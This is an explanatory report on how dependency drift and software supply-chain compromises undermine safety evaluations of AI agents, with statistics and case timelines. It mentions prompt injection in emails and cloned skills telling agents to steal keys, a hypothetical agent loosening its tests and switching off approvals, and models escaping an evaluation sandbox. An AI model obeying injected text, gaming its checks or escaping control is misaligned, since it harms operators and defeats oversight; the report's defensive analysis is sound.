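# How changing software dependencies affect safety guarantees for AI agents

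## What does an AI agent depend on, and what does testing it establish?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The model only turns text into text. The software around it gives the model a task and a list of possible actions, such as searching the web or sending an email. It carries out the action the model picks, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until the task ends. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) calls all of this surrounding software the "harness".

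The organisation that runs an agent, its operator, usually writes very little of it. Most of the agent consists of dependencies, which are components that it needs to run but that someone else makes. Their makers keep working on them after the operator has put the agent together. Before giving an agent access to real accounts, a careful operator commissions a safety evaluation, a set of trials that measures how often the agent does something harmful, such as obeying an instruction that an attacker has hidden in an email. The result applies to the combination of components in use on the date of the trials. How long it stays informative depends on which components change afterwards, who changes them, and whether the operator notices.

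Consider an agent that a small software company uses to handle bug reports. It reads the support mailbox, looks for the fault in the company's code repository, proposes a repair and drafts a reply to the customer. This example agent has:

- one hosted model, which it reaches over the internet;
- one framework package, which runs the cycle of model call and action;
- ten MCP servers, programs that offer it tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools;
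- three skills, reusable bundles of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a kind of task.

Two of the ten servers give access to email and the code repository, and the rest cover services such as the issue tracker, the calendar and web search. Six run on their vendors' machines, and the company runs the other four itself, as packages. The agent can read without approval, but an employee has to approve every outgoing email and every change to the main code. Anyone can write to the support mailbox, so an attacker can put text in front of the model without breaking into anything.

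### The layers, and who can change them

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and the operator requests it by name. A downloaded model is a file of weights, the numbers that training produces, stored on the operator's disk. The system prompt is the standing instruction that precedes every task. Some agents also keep a memory between sessions. Like the system prompt, this memory is part of the model's input, but the agent rewrites it as it works. The agent also depends on its framework, the software packages the framework needs, MCP servers, skills, and the remote services its tools reach, such as the mail provider, the code host, and the open web.

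| Part | Who can change it | How the operator finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The provider | Providers generally announce new versions and retirements; changes to serving or routing behind the same name may come without notice |
| Downloaded model | The operator | The operator makes the change |
| System prompt and memory | The operator, the vendor of a ready-made agent, and the agent itself where it writes memory | By reading the text the model receives |
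| Framework, packages and locally run MCP servers | Their maintainers, through new releases that the operator installs | By comparing the installed versions |
| Remote MCP servers | The companies that run them | Through an optional notice when the list of tools changes |
| Skills | Their authors, and anyone who can write to the files | By comparing the files |
| Remote services | Their owners | From release notes, where the owner publishes any |
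| Permissions | The operator, and users who answer approval prompts | From settings and logs |

In this table and below, a maintainer is a person or account able to publish new versions of a package. In most rows, someone outside the company starts the change. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, write that each party along the chain typically sees and controls only the components it manages, and that no one observes the whole. They add that evaluators mostly test either the model alone or the finished application as a black box, which leaves the parts in between unexamined.

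An inventory of an agent's components would help, but the usual kind, a software bill of materials, lists packages and omits what matters most here. In *AGENTFLOW*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran several inventory tools for AI software on 100 agent programs. One tool produced 3,615 entries, mostly models and packages, but no prompts, tools or links between components. The researchers' own analyser listed 2,295 components and 1,008 links. All these counts use the researchers' own scheme, which favours their tool, but a small program in the same paper shows why links matter. One agent searches the web and can hand its work to another, which can send email, and a setting on the email tool requires approval every time. If someone detached the approval rule from the email tool, an inventory that lists the two separately would not change.

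### How a package arrives

Packages are the best-documented layer because software engineers have long had tools for tracking them. Developers install packages by name from public catalogues called registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Each release has a version number, which by convention has three parts, such as 2.4.1. Developers increase the first number when a release breaks code written for earlier versions, the second when it adds features, and the third when it only fixes bugs.

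Developers usually specify a range of versions in the project file rather than one exact version. In npm, for example, ^2.4.1 allows any version from 2.4.1 up to, but not including, 3.0.0. The installer then performs dependency resolution, in which it looks up the available versions, picks one inside the range (normally the newest), reads that package's own list of dependencies and their ranges, and repeats the process until nothing is missing. Most of the installed packages can be transitive dependencies, which are dependencies of other dependencies that the developers did not list themselves.

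Two developers who run the same install command on the same project file a week apart may therefore get different code. A lockfile prevents this by recording the exact version of every installed package and usually its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the package's contents. An installer that works from the lockfile stops if a fingerprint doesn't match. Fixing a dependency to an exact version or hash is called pinning.

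A lockfile covers only the packages that the installer fetched under it. In the example agent, these are the framework, its dependencies and perhaps the four local MCP servers. The local servers may not be covered because operators often start them with a command that fetches the package by name at launch. If the command doesn't specify a version, the server may be newer than the one the evaluators tested, regardless of what the lockfile records. The lockfile does not cover the hosted model, the six remote servers or the mail provider.

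### How a tool definition arrives

The model receives its tool definitions later than this, while the agent is running. Each definition consists of a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which lists the parameters the tool accepts. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, the agent's client software sends each server a tools/list request, and the server returns the definitions it offers at that moment. The client normally places them in the model's input, next to the system prompt and the customer's email. The model uses the definitions to choose a tool and write the arguments. The client then sends the call to the server and adds the result to the model's input.

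A tool description is part program and part prompt. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) point out that editing a description changes what an agent does without changing any code or package version, and that conventional supply-chain tools do not check descriptions. They sell software for governing agents and present an argument without measurements, but the specification supports their main point, because the fields it lists for a tool definition do not include a version number.

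The set of tools on a server may change over time. Since July 2026, client and server have also had no opening exchange in which to agree on a set, because that month's version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) removed the handshake and the session and made every request independent. Two mechanisms keep the client roughly up to date. First, the server states how long the client may treat its copy of the tool list as fresh, such as the five minutes used as an example in the Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026). This period is only a hint, and the server may change the tools sooner. Second, the server can send a notice when its list changes, but only to clients that have subscribed, and the specification recommends but does not require sending it.

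So an evaluator can save the list at 10:00 and the agent can work from a different one at 10:06, even if every party follows the standard. The agent can also keep using an outdated list after the server's has changed. In a feature request titled *MCP* on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user reported that the company's command-line agent ignored the notice of a changed list and kept the old tools until the session restarted. This is one user's report about one product, but it means that the server's current list is weak evidence of which tools the model is working with.

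### What a test result supports

The evaluated configuration is the exact set of parts and permissions that the evaluators tested. It can be written as a tuple:

C = (M, P, F, D, T, K, R, A)

Here M is the model with its settings, P the prompts and any stored memory, F the framework, D the packages, T the MCP servers with their tool definitions, K the skills, R the remote services and A the permissions. E is the test conditions: the tasks, the attacks, the sandbox (the isolated computer on which the agent runs), the time limits and the grading method. The true failure rate, q(C, E), depends on both the configuration C and the test conditions E. Running a number of trials supports a statement of the form "q(C, E) is at most u, with 95% confidence", which applies only to the C and E that were tested.

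The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of governments that includes the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to define in advance exactly what they are measuring, because the definition limits the claims that the results can support. It also advises them to make test conditions as close to real use as practical. The guidance is mainly for testing models, and it notes that agents raise further questions about the design of the surrounding software and the configuration of the sandbox.

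*AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risks in agents that operate a workspace, includes results for one harness, Hermes, with three different models, each run once on the same 328 cases. Attacks succeeded in 212 cases (65%) with GPT-5.5, 260 (79%) with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 294 (90%) with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If the cases are independent, the 95% Wilson intervals are about 59–70%, 75–83% and 86–92%, which do not overlap. Changing only the model, M, moved the attack success rate by up to 25 percentage points, far more than chance in 328 trials would explain.

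A perfect score would not rule out failures either. If an agent resisted all 328 attacks, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/328), or about 0.9%. This calculation treats the cases as a random sample of the attacks that matter, but researchers write such cases by hand. NIST, the US standards institute, has published statistical methods for estimating a model's accuracy beyond the particular questions in a benchmark, and tried them on 22 models. Such methods can extend a claim from the listed cases to others of the same kind, but not to an attacker who studies the agent and picks whatever works.

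An agent's test results depend on the other entries of the tuple as well as on M. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 programming tasks in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. Safety results can change by much more. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in an evaluation built after a security incident, models' propensity to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold under the production harness and system prompt. This figure comes from one evaluation, but it is reason enough not to assume that a bare model's score applies to an agent, or that one agent's score applies to another.

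### What evaluators write down

Checking whether C has changed requires a record of what C was, and published records are usually incomplete. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined 50,461 published results, each a score for one model on one measure of one benchmark. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one item from a minimal list needed to repeat the test, and 93.9% lacked the temperature, a setting that controls randomness in the model's output. Every result on an agent benchmark lacked the evaluation plan and the limits imposed on the run. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside party filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average and the developer filled in none. Evaluators may hold fuller records in private. The minimal list has no separate field for package versions, tool definitions, skills or permissions,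 so the audit could not count how often those are absent.

Some teams keep better records. *AlphaEval* (2026), an evaluation of commercial agents, lists each product's exact version, its interface and the models it ran, and logs every tool call. It includes two versions of Codex because some models did not work with the newer one. It leaves temperature and similar settings at each product's defaults. A similar table for the example agent would identify F, and would identify M as precisely as a model's name can. It would not include the text of the tool definitions in T, the skill files in K, the state of the remote services in R or the approval rules in A. Even a careful archive can omit a dependency. The software environment published with *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) pins the packages for the analysis but leaves out the client that calls the model.

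Agents provide limited records of their own configuration. Gertler and colleagues searched the documentation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for records of the configuration at the start of a run, the changes made during it and the state at the end. They found that the product produced no dedicated record of any of these, although its logs and file histories allow a partial reconstruction. Their entry starts from a September 2025 version, so later releases may record more.

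### Three ways the claim can lapse

A sound test result remains true of the configuration and conditions that produced it, but applying it to the agent running today may no longer be justified.

The simplest case is replacement, where the company installs a new release of the framework, moves to a new model or connects an eleventh MCP server, and some entry in C now has a different name, version or hash. Anyone with a full record of the old configuration can find the difference by comparing the two. Gertler and colleagues would count a change as material whenever it alters any component of the harness, the model paired with it, or the ability to keep and reverse changes. Regulators define material changes differently. Gertler and colleagues use a broad definition because some agents can edit their own configuration. For example, an agent could loosen a test so that it accepts unfinished work,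 give a new tool write access, and then switch off the approval that guarded the tool. Each step might not look alarming on its own, but together they remove most of the control that the evaluators observed.

A component can also change its behaviour while keeping the same name and version. For example, the vendor of a remote MCP server may deploy new code behind the same tool definitions, or a model provider may send requests for the same model name to a different system. Oswal and Cadeddu give the related example of a tag (a movable label on a package or disk image) that points to different contents after the operator has checked it. Operators can detect changes by comparing hashes of anything they can download, including retagged images, skill files and tool descriptions. They can't hash model weights on a provider's computers or code on a vendor's, so they can only test the behaviour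 again.

Finally, attackers can learn something new while everything in C stays the same. Somebody may publish a flaw in a package that the agent has always contained, or find wording that gets the model to comply. The old test conditions E then no longer cover the attacks that the agent faces. Before its July 2026 incident, OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox involved, but models under evaluation escaped by chaining together previously unknown flaws in a package service inside it. The example is imperfect because the main model involved was new, but the flaws became dangerous without any change to the sandbox. An operator who prevents all drift, meaning any change in a component or its behaviour after the evaluation, is still exposed to this kind of lapse. Comparing configuration records or repeating the original attacks would not reveal it, so the evaluators would have to add the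 new attacks to their tests.

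## How many packages and people does an agent rely on?

The company with the example agent chose five packages: one framework and the four MCP servers that it runs itself. Its installer will fetch many more as transitive dependencies, and every package has at least one maintainer. Researchers measure this growth with a ratio, amplification, which is the number of transitive dependencies divided by the number of direct ones. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, writes it as

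α(p) = |D_transitive(p)| / max(|D_direct(p)|, 1)

where p is a project and the bars count the packages in a set. The "max" prevents a division by zero when a project lists no dependencies.

### A small tree, counted by hand

Suppose a project file lists three packages: a framework, a client for the model's interface, and a reader for settings files. The framework needs the client, a data validator and a template engine. The client needs the validator and a web library, and the web library needs a list of security certificates. The settings reader needs no other packages.

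The direct dependencies are the framework, the client and the reader. The transitive ones are the validator, the template engine, the web library and the certificate list. The validator counts once even though two packages need it, and the client counts as direct because the project file lists it. The installer therefore fetches seven packages, and amplification is 4/3, or about 1.3. If one person maintains both the validator and the template engine, and each of the other five has two maintainers of its own, eleven people can change what the next installation contains.

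A low ratio can simply mean a long list of direct dependencies, so the total is also worth checking in the measurements below. If the developers add the validator and the web library to their project file, the tree has five direct and two transitive dependencies, and amplification falls to 0.4, but the installer still fetches the same seven packages from the same eleven people.

### Measurements of package registries

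*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known count, which traced the direct and indirect dependencies of all 676,539 packages on npm in April 2018. Anyone who installed an average package was implicitly trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, not counting development dependencies, which only a package's own developers install. Between 2011 and 2018, the average number of direct dependencies rose only from 1.3 to 2.8, but the average full dependency tree grew to about 80 packages. The 10,000 most popular packages relied on fewer maintainers, about 20 on average, although 643 of them relied on more than 100 each.

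npm was not unusual. Decan, Mens and Grosjean (2017), in *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems*, looked at packages that had at least one dependency, as of January 2017. The median package in npm, NuGet (for .NET) and Cargo (for Rust) listed two direct dependencies, but half of these packages needed at least 21, 27 and 41 packages respectively, counting the direct ones. The ratio was growing in those three registries and stable in the other four. CRAN, the registry for the R language, had one of the lower ratios, which the researchers put down to its strict rules: maintainers must keep their packages working with the latest release of everything they depend on, or CRAN archives them.

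Arafat's more recent study covers 500 projects, 50 from each of ten registries, and uses each registry's own installer to work out the full tree. Four of the ten are enough to show the pattern:

| Registry | Mean amplification (95% interval) | Median | Mean total packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven (Java) | 24.70 (11.8–40.9) | 4.00 | 80.3 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 4.32 (1.5–8.5) | 0.96 | 83.7 |
| PyPI (Python) | 1.50 (1.1–2.0) | 1.00 | 10.2 |
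| Cargo (Rust) | 0.97 (0.7–1.3) | 0.75 | 28.8 |

Arafat concludes that Java projects deserve more auditing than JavaScript ones, contrary to npm's reputation, but the evidence is weaker than the means suggest. Fifty popular projects are a small sample, and a few extreme trees pull the Maven mean far above its median. The study also counts development dependencies for npm but only compile and runtime dependencies for Maven. The average npm project lists 30.9 direct dependencies, eleven times the figure that Zimmermann and colleagues found, and a longer list lowers the ratio, as it did in the small tree. Cargo may be affected in the same way. Its ratio was among the highest in 2017 but is nearly the lowest in Arafat's study, which also counts development dependencies for Cargo. Maven and npm projects are almost equal in total packages.

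The low PyPI figure is probably the most reliable of the four, since its interval is narrow and no project in the sample had a ratio above 5. It is also the most relevant to agents, because many agent frameworks are Python packages.

### From registries to agents

Agent frameworks have more dependencies than the average Python package. *ADK Arena* (2026), a comparison of 51 agent frameworks, counts 1,223 dependency entries in an appendix, or about 24 per framework. The PyPI projects in Arafat's study average 4.2 direct dependencies. The two studies may count optional dependencies differently, but the gap is large. Of the 51 frameworks, 38 require the same data-validation library, pydantic.

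The appendix also shows that package metadata can be incomplete. Of 54 links from one framework to another, 40 (74%) appear only in the code, where one framework imports another that its metadata doesn't list, so a count based on metadata misses them. Installing the first framework doesn't install the second, and users discover the link when the program reaches the import and fails.

*MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) recorded 662,693 direct dependencies for 78,302 candidate MCP server projects, or about 8.5 each. This average is rough because some candidates are not servers and the crawler read only the dependency files in the top folder of each GitHub repository.

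These figures allow a crude estimate for the example agent. If its five packages were average PyPI projects in Arafat's sample, each would bring about 10 others, making 56 in all. If they were average npm packages of 2018, each would bring 79, making 400. Shared dependencies would reduce both totals, while the long dependency lists of agent frameworks would raise the lower one. So by choosing five packages, the company probably comes to rely on several dozen to a few hundred. npm in 2018 had about one trusted maintainer for every two trusted packages, so the number of people could reach the low hundreds.

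This estimate leaves out everything that runs on other companies' machines. The six remote MCP servers have dependencies too, but only their vendors can list them. The model provider runs a much larger stack. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examines a reference stack of 48 open-source projects for collecting data and for training and serving models. The projects list 4,664 direct dependencies, which lead to 11,508 transitive packages, about 2.5 times as many. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code, and their dependencies add another 309 million, nearly four times as many. These figures are undercounts because the study did not trace transitive dependencies for C and C++ components. No single operator would run all 48 projects, but an operator who uses a hosted model depends on a similar stack without seeing it.

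Models can also rely on other models, as 42.8% do in the dataset behind *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025).

Even the list of MCP servers can be hard to find. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications that connect to these servers. Most (85.2%) keep their server list in a file, but developers have not settled on a name for it, and no package manager reads it. An auditor can look up a project's npm packages in package.json, but has to study each application to find its list of MCP servers.

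### Recovering the dependencies of skills

A skill's dependencies are even harder to count, because skill authors usually describe them in prose. A skill's main file might contain instructions to install a package, follow another skill for one step and then post the result through an MCP server. For *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built an analyser that turns such files into a dependency graph and ran it on 1.43 million public skills.

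The analyser first separates the file's structured header, which usually holds a name and description, from the body. It then collects every possible mention of a package, another skill or an outside service, and assesses the evidence for each. An installation command counts as a dependency without further checks. A package name in ordinary text counts only if the registry has a package of exactly that name and the surrounding words suggest that the skill needs it. Many skills share names, so the analyser looks for a matching repository or file path when the text mentions another skill. It records doubtful mentions as notes and leaves them out of the graph.

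Next, the analyser follows each dependency. It looks up a package's own dependencies on the local machine or in the registry. If a skill uses another skill, the analyser finds that skill's file, analyses it in the same way and adds the result to the graph. Skills can refer to each other in circles, so it keeps a list of those it has visited and stops when it reaches one again. It records outside services but doesn't trace what they depend on.

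To check the analyser, two researchers independently marked the dependencies in 500 skills. They recorded 1,583 and 1,590 dependencies, and agreed on 1,581. According to their final list, 92% of the analyser's findings were correct (precision), and it found 98% of the true dependencies (recall). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.95. A language model with a fixed prompt scored 0.52, and the best conventional inventory tool scored 0.58 on packages, the only dependencies it could detect. On a further 100 skills with dependency trees three to five levels deep, the analyser again scored 0.95.

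These results are strong, but the analyser's precision could be somewhat below 0.92 on the full collection of skills. The researchers selected the 500 skills so that every kind of dependency evidence would be well represented. Most skills in the full collection have no dependencies, which gives the analyser more chances to report one that isn't there.

### What the skills depend on

The collection comes from SkillsMP, a catalogue of public skill files on GitHub, as it stood on 6 June 2026. The researchers could download 87.4% of the listed skills and found at least one dependency in 36.60% of those. Of the downloaded skills, 22.25% used an outside service, 15.48% a package and 8.92% another skill. If the example agent's three skills were drawn at random from this collection, the chance that at least one had a dependency would be about 75%.

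Few skill authors declare dependencies in a form that software can read. Only 1.40% of skills have a header field that could list them. Even if every skill with such a field had dependencies, fewer than 4% of the skills with dependencies would have the field. Only 20.12% of skills state a version, so an evaluator has to record a hash to identify the other four-fifths. A name isn't enough, because 58.73% of skills share theirs with at least one other, and skills with the same name nearly always contain different files.

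Most dependency trees are small. Median amplification is 0.5, or one transitive dependency for every two direct ones, but it reaches 23 at the 90th percentile and 130.5 at the 99th. Jia and colleagues inspected some of the extreme cases and found that many were coordinators, which are skills that name a few other skills and delegate the work to them. One skill for designing web pages in the style of Windows 95 lists three other skills and no packages, but its full graph has 1,938 components, including 1,754 packages.

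Someone who reads only the top-level file would miss most of the packages. Each pairing of a skill with a package in its graph is one exposure, and skills inherit 71.87% of their npm exposures and 73.33% of their PyPI exposures from other skills. For example, 1,495 skills directly require the npm package rimraf, and another 5,160 get it through a skill they use.

These graphs show what a skill can bring in, which may be more than the agent loads on a given task, because the analyser includes optional dependencies and the agent may not follow every reference to another skill. A package installer, by contrast, fetches everything on its list.

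### Concentrated reuse and circular dependencies

Developers tend to reuse the same few components. The Gini coefficient, economists' usual measure of inequality, measures this concentration on a scale from 0, when every component has equally many dependents, to 1, when a single component has them all. Four packages with 97, 1, 1 and 1 dependents would score 0.96 after the standard correction for the number of packages. Decan and colleagues measured values from 0.77 for NuGet to 0.87 for npm in 2017. Jia and colleagues report 0.925 for links from skills to other skills and 0.944 for links from skills to packages.

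The 20 most used packages account for only about 8.8% of the links, so a score of 0.944 doesn't mean that a handful of packages account for nearly all of them. Since no other package is used more than those 20, covering half of all links would take at least 114 packages. This core is small compared with the millions of packages in existence, but it's still a lot for one team to watch.

Concentration looks more severe when researchers count indirect dependencies and group packages by maintainer. Zimmermann and colleagues built a group of npm maintainers by repeatedly adding the one who could affect the most packages not already covered. The first 20 could together affect more than half of the registry, and a different 20 might affect even more, since this method doesn't always find the group with the widest reach. The number of maintainers who could each affect more than 10,000 packages rose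 from 59 in 2015 to 391 in 2018.

The same concentration makes shared reviewing worthwhile. The researchers estimate that vetting the 1,500 packages with the most dependents would cut the number of unvetted packages behind an average npm package tenfold. Keeping up with new releases would be difficult, because checking just one from each of the top 400 packages would mean reading more than 100,000 changed lines.

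Skills also depend on each other in circles, and 30.41% of skills with dependencies have at least one circle in their graph. In one collection, a skill for searching Microsoft Defender data relies on a second skill to design detection rules, and that second skill is linked in both directions with two more. A larger collection has 140 skills about storing bitcoin that refer to one another. Installing any skill in such a cluster can bring in all the rest, and an edit to one can affect how every other works. An evaluator therefore needs to test and record the whole cluster, even if the operator asked for only one skill. Some agent frameworks also depend on each other, and *ADK Arena*'s appendix lists three such pairs, including LangChain and LangGraph.

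### Warning signs below the top level

Jia and colleagues then searched the graphs for components that security researchers had already reported as dangerous and for suspicious patterns in the text, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it immediately. For each warning sign, they counted the skills exposed to it, directly or through a dependency, and calculated the share exposed only through a dependency.

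| Sign | Skills reached | Only through a dependency |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading and running remote code | 6,097 | 64% |
| Dangerous code patterns | 3,342 | 78% |
| Prompt injection (text that tries to take over the agent) | 1,413 | 65% |
| axios, an npm package that attackers once compromised | 3,413 | 98% |
| MCP services with publicly reported problems | 29 | 93% |
| Skills that researchers had reported as malicious | 194 | 13% |

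In most rows, a reviewer who opened only the top-level skill would miss more than half of the cases. In the last row, however, only 26 of the 194 skills with a known malicious label in their graph had it solely through a dependency, so a top-level check could have caught the other 168. Checking names against a list of known malicious skills is therefore useful even without a full graph.

The other rows also need careful reading. A text pattern is a reason to look more closely, and the researchers do not treat it as a confirmed flaw. Many legitimate installation guides, for example, tell users to download a script and run it. A skill that needs axios is at risk only if it receives a bad version, which can happen because many of the installation commands don't specify a version. The signs are also rare, and the most common one in the table appeared in about 0.4% of all the skills.

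### Does a deeper tree mean more risk?

Depth shows how many people could introduce a problem, but not how likely they are to do so. Arafat acknowledges this limit in the study's own measure, noting that a project with 100 well-maintained dependencies may be safer than one with 10 unmaintained ones.

As an invented example, suppose an agent relies on 100 packages, each with an independent 0.01% chance of a harmful release in a given year. The probability of at least one harmful release is 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 1%. A second agent relies on one package, whose only publisher reuses an old password and has a 5% chance of losing control of the account. The second agent has about five times the risk, even though it relies on fewer packages. The chances for the 100 packages may not be independent, because one person may own many of them and a single stolen password would then expose them all,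 so it is useful to count maintainers as well as packages.

Zimmermann and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.495) between the number of packages that an npm package trusts and the number of known vulnerabilities that affect it. A linear relationship of that strength accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Some of the correlation is expected, because a package that trusts more packages has more chances to include a flawed one. The analysis also covers only published flaws, most of them presumably accidental, so it provides little evidence about the risk from maintainers who turn malicious or lose control of their accounts.

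Problems in deep dependencies are harder to notice. In March 2016 a developer removed left-pad, an npm package of a few lines, which broke more than 5,000 packages that depended on it directly or indirectly. Decan and colleagues recount that some maintainers of those packages had not known they were using left-pad. Removing a package causes an error message, but a deep dependency that keeps working and behaves differently may not.

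A package's depth in the dependency tree does not limit what it can do. Zimmermann and colleagues noted that npm packages, whether direct or indirect dependencies, ran with all the privileges of the application that loaded them. In the example agent, a package five levels below the framework could run in the same process as the framework and read the same mailbox password. A careless publisher matters less if the package runs in a sandbox with no passwords or network access. An operator can often sandbox one MCP server this way more easily than a library inside the framework.

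The more packages an agent depends on, the sooner its evaluation goes out of date, even if every maintainer is careful. If 100 packages each publish one release a year at random times, a new release appears every three to four days on average. Most of these releases will not affect how the agent behaves, but the evaluators tested none of them.

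## What happens when a maintainer or publisher is compromised?

Every maintainer of an agent's packages can publish a new version, and the operator's next installation may fetch it. The registry checks that each upload comes from an account or process with permission to publish. This check doesn't establish whether the account's owner is the person using it, or what that person intends. Anyone who gains permission to publish can send code to every downstream project under a name its developers already trust.

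### How hostile code gets a trusted name

The simplest way to compromise a publisher is to steal an account or a publishing token, a long password that lets software publish without a person logging in. In March 2026, attackers used a stolen token to publish malicious versions of axios by hand, as Likhith (2026) recounts in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, an analysis for the security company StepSecurity. Axios is an npm package for web requests, and thousands of public skills depend on it.

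Many projects now publish through a release pipeline, an automated process that builds the package from the source code and sends it to the registry. An attacker who controls the source code can use the pipeline to publish malware. On 4 August 2026, someone did this to keyv, a small npm library for storing data. According to Likhith, the attacker got into the maintainer's account on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, added malware to the project and triggered its normal release process. The malware stole publishing credentials from the computers it reached and used them to publish itself inside other people's packages. It spread to 444 packages in under four hours. A year earlier, attackers used a flaw in the pipeline of Nx, a popular build tool, to steal the project's npm token. Their malware tried to get AI coding tools on victims' computers to search for files worth stealing.

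Some attackers earn permission to publish a package instead of stealing it. In 2018 the maintainer of event-stream, an npm package he no longer used, handed it to a volunteer who had offered to help. The volunteer added a new dependency, which later contained code for stealing bitcoin from users of one wallet program. A contributor to xz, a compression library found in most Linux systems, did useful work for more than two years and became a co-maintainer before hiding a back door in two releases in early 2024. An engineer, Andres Freund, discovered it while investigating why remote logins had slowed slightly.

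A publisher can also attract users with a harmless tool and then make it malicious. The npm package postmark-mcp was an unofficial MCP server for sending email through the Postmark service. After about fifteen clean versions, its publisher released a version in September 2025 that secretly sent a copy of every email to an outside address.

Attackers have since done the same with skills, on a larger scale. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign that the security company Zenity Labs found on skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel. The attackers copied existing skills under nearly identical names and left the copies harmless until many people had installed them. Then they added instructions telling the agent to collect and send out passwords and keys. Reviewing a copy at installation would not have caught instructions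 that were added later.

Malware can sometimes run without the victim installing anything. In June 2026 Microsoft disabled more than 70 of its GitHub repositories while it investigated a breach. Researchers quoted in 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* said the malware in them stole credentials when someone opened the code in an AI coding tool such as Claude Code. The keyv attacker planted files for the same purpose. The example agent, which reads a code repository to look for faults, could be exposed to malware this way even if every package in its lockfile were clean.

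### Cases that touched agents

The table covers attacks on agent software, attacks that used agents, and attacks on packages that agents commonly install. The download figures show normal use of a component, and most of those downloads would not have included a hostile version.

| Date | Component | Route | From release to removal | Usual downloads | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
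| August 2025 | Nx, a build tool (npm) | Token stolen through the release pipeline | 4–5 hours | Over 4 million a week | A user reported it on GitHub |
| September 2025 | postmark-mcp, an MCP server (npm) | Publisher changed an established tool | About a week | About 1,500 a week | A security company noticed the new behaviour |
| March 2026 | axios (npm) | Stolen token | About 3 hours | About 100 million a week | Security companies' scanners |
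| 4 August 2026 | keyv 6.0.0 (npm) | Maintainer's GitHub account | About 1 hour 40 minutes | 153.7 million a week | A scanner within minutes; first public alarm after 43 minutes |
| Reported August 2026 | Cloned skills (skills.sh) | Copies changed after adoption | Unknown | 1.7 million installs in total for one family | An investigation by Zenity Labs |
| 17 November 2026 | Microsoft's agent-framework 1.26.1 (PyPI) | Unconfirmed | 31 minutes | 41,000 a week | A scanner, after 22 minutes |
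| 17 November 2026 | agent-framework 1.26.2 (PyPI) | Unconfirmed | 8 minutes | 41,000 a week | A scanner, after 4 minutes |

Security companies supplied most of these times because the registries published few of their own. The keyv times come from Likhith's timeline. For agent-framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents, StepSecurity recorded when PyPI blocked each version, and *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the times. The scanner in the last two rows belongs to SafeDep, another security company, whose *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026) describes the attack.

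The cause of the agent-framework attack is still unclear. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (McCarthy, Piper and Read, 2026) found no malicious code in the project's main source code and concluded that somebody may have uploaded the first malicious version directly to PyPI. SafeDep noticed that PyPI listed a second maintainer whose account was created on the day of the attack. PyPI doesn't publish who uploaded which file, so the account's involvement is suspected but unconfirmed.

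Repeating the agent's safety evaluation would probably not have exposed the keyv or agent-framework malware. The keyv malware ran during installation, and the library code in keyv 6.0.0 was identical to that in the preceding test version. The agent-framework malware ran separately from the program that started it, and SafeDep notes that it would not have slowed down a test run. Evaluators who repeated their hidden-instruction trials would have seen the model make the same choices and reported the same failure rate, while the malware sent the agent's passwords to an attacker.

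Another reason a server like postmark-mcp is hard to catch is that the employee in the example agent approves each outgoing email before the server receives it, and so never sees a copy that the server adds afterwards. A test that checks only whether the right customer got the right message would also miss the extra copy. Of these cases, an evaluation is most likely to catch the cloned skills, because the agent itself carries out the theft, but only if the evaluators test the changed versions.

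### Time to detection and removal

In another case with a well-documented timeline, attackers published malicious releases on 8 September 2025 through the account of an npm developer whose packages were very widely used. Snyk's *npm supply chain attack via open source maintainer compromise* puts the first of these releases at about 13:00 UTC. Someone alerted the developer on social media at 14:16, and npm told them at 19:59 that all the malicious versions had been removed.

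With this case added, the known times from release to removal are 8 minutes, 31 minutes, 1 hour 40 minutes, about 3 hours, 4–5 hours, 7 hours and about a week, with a median of about 3 hours. Where the detection time is known, it was between 4 minutes and about 2 hours, except for postmark-mcp. Most of the time before removal can pass after detection. In the September 2025 attack, more than four-fifths of the seven hours passed after the developer had received the warning.

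An attack can also continue after the best-known package is removed. By 18:10 on the day of the keyv attack, all 11 packages from the first stage were back to safe versions, but Likhith found that two packages infected later, one from the photo-editing company Picsart and one from the delivery company Deliveroo, still had malware in their newest versions. Both infected versions had been available for more than seven hours.

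Detection took much longer in older data. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), by Ohm, Plate and colleagues, covers 174 malicious packages from several registries, most of them published between 2015 and 2019. On average, 209 days passed between a package's release and the first public report about it. Some of the improvement since then is real, because several companies now scan new releases within minutes. But most of the 174 were obscure packages with names resembling popular ones, and few people had reason to look at them, while the recent cases involve some of the most closely watched packages in the world.

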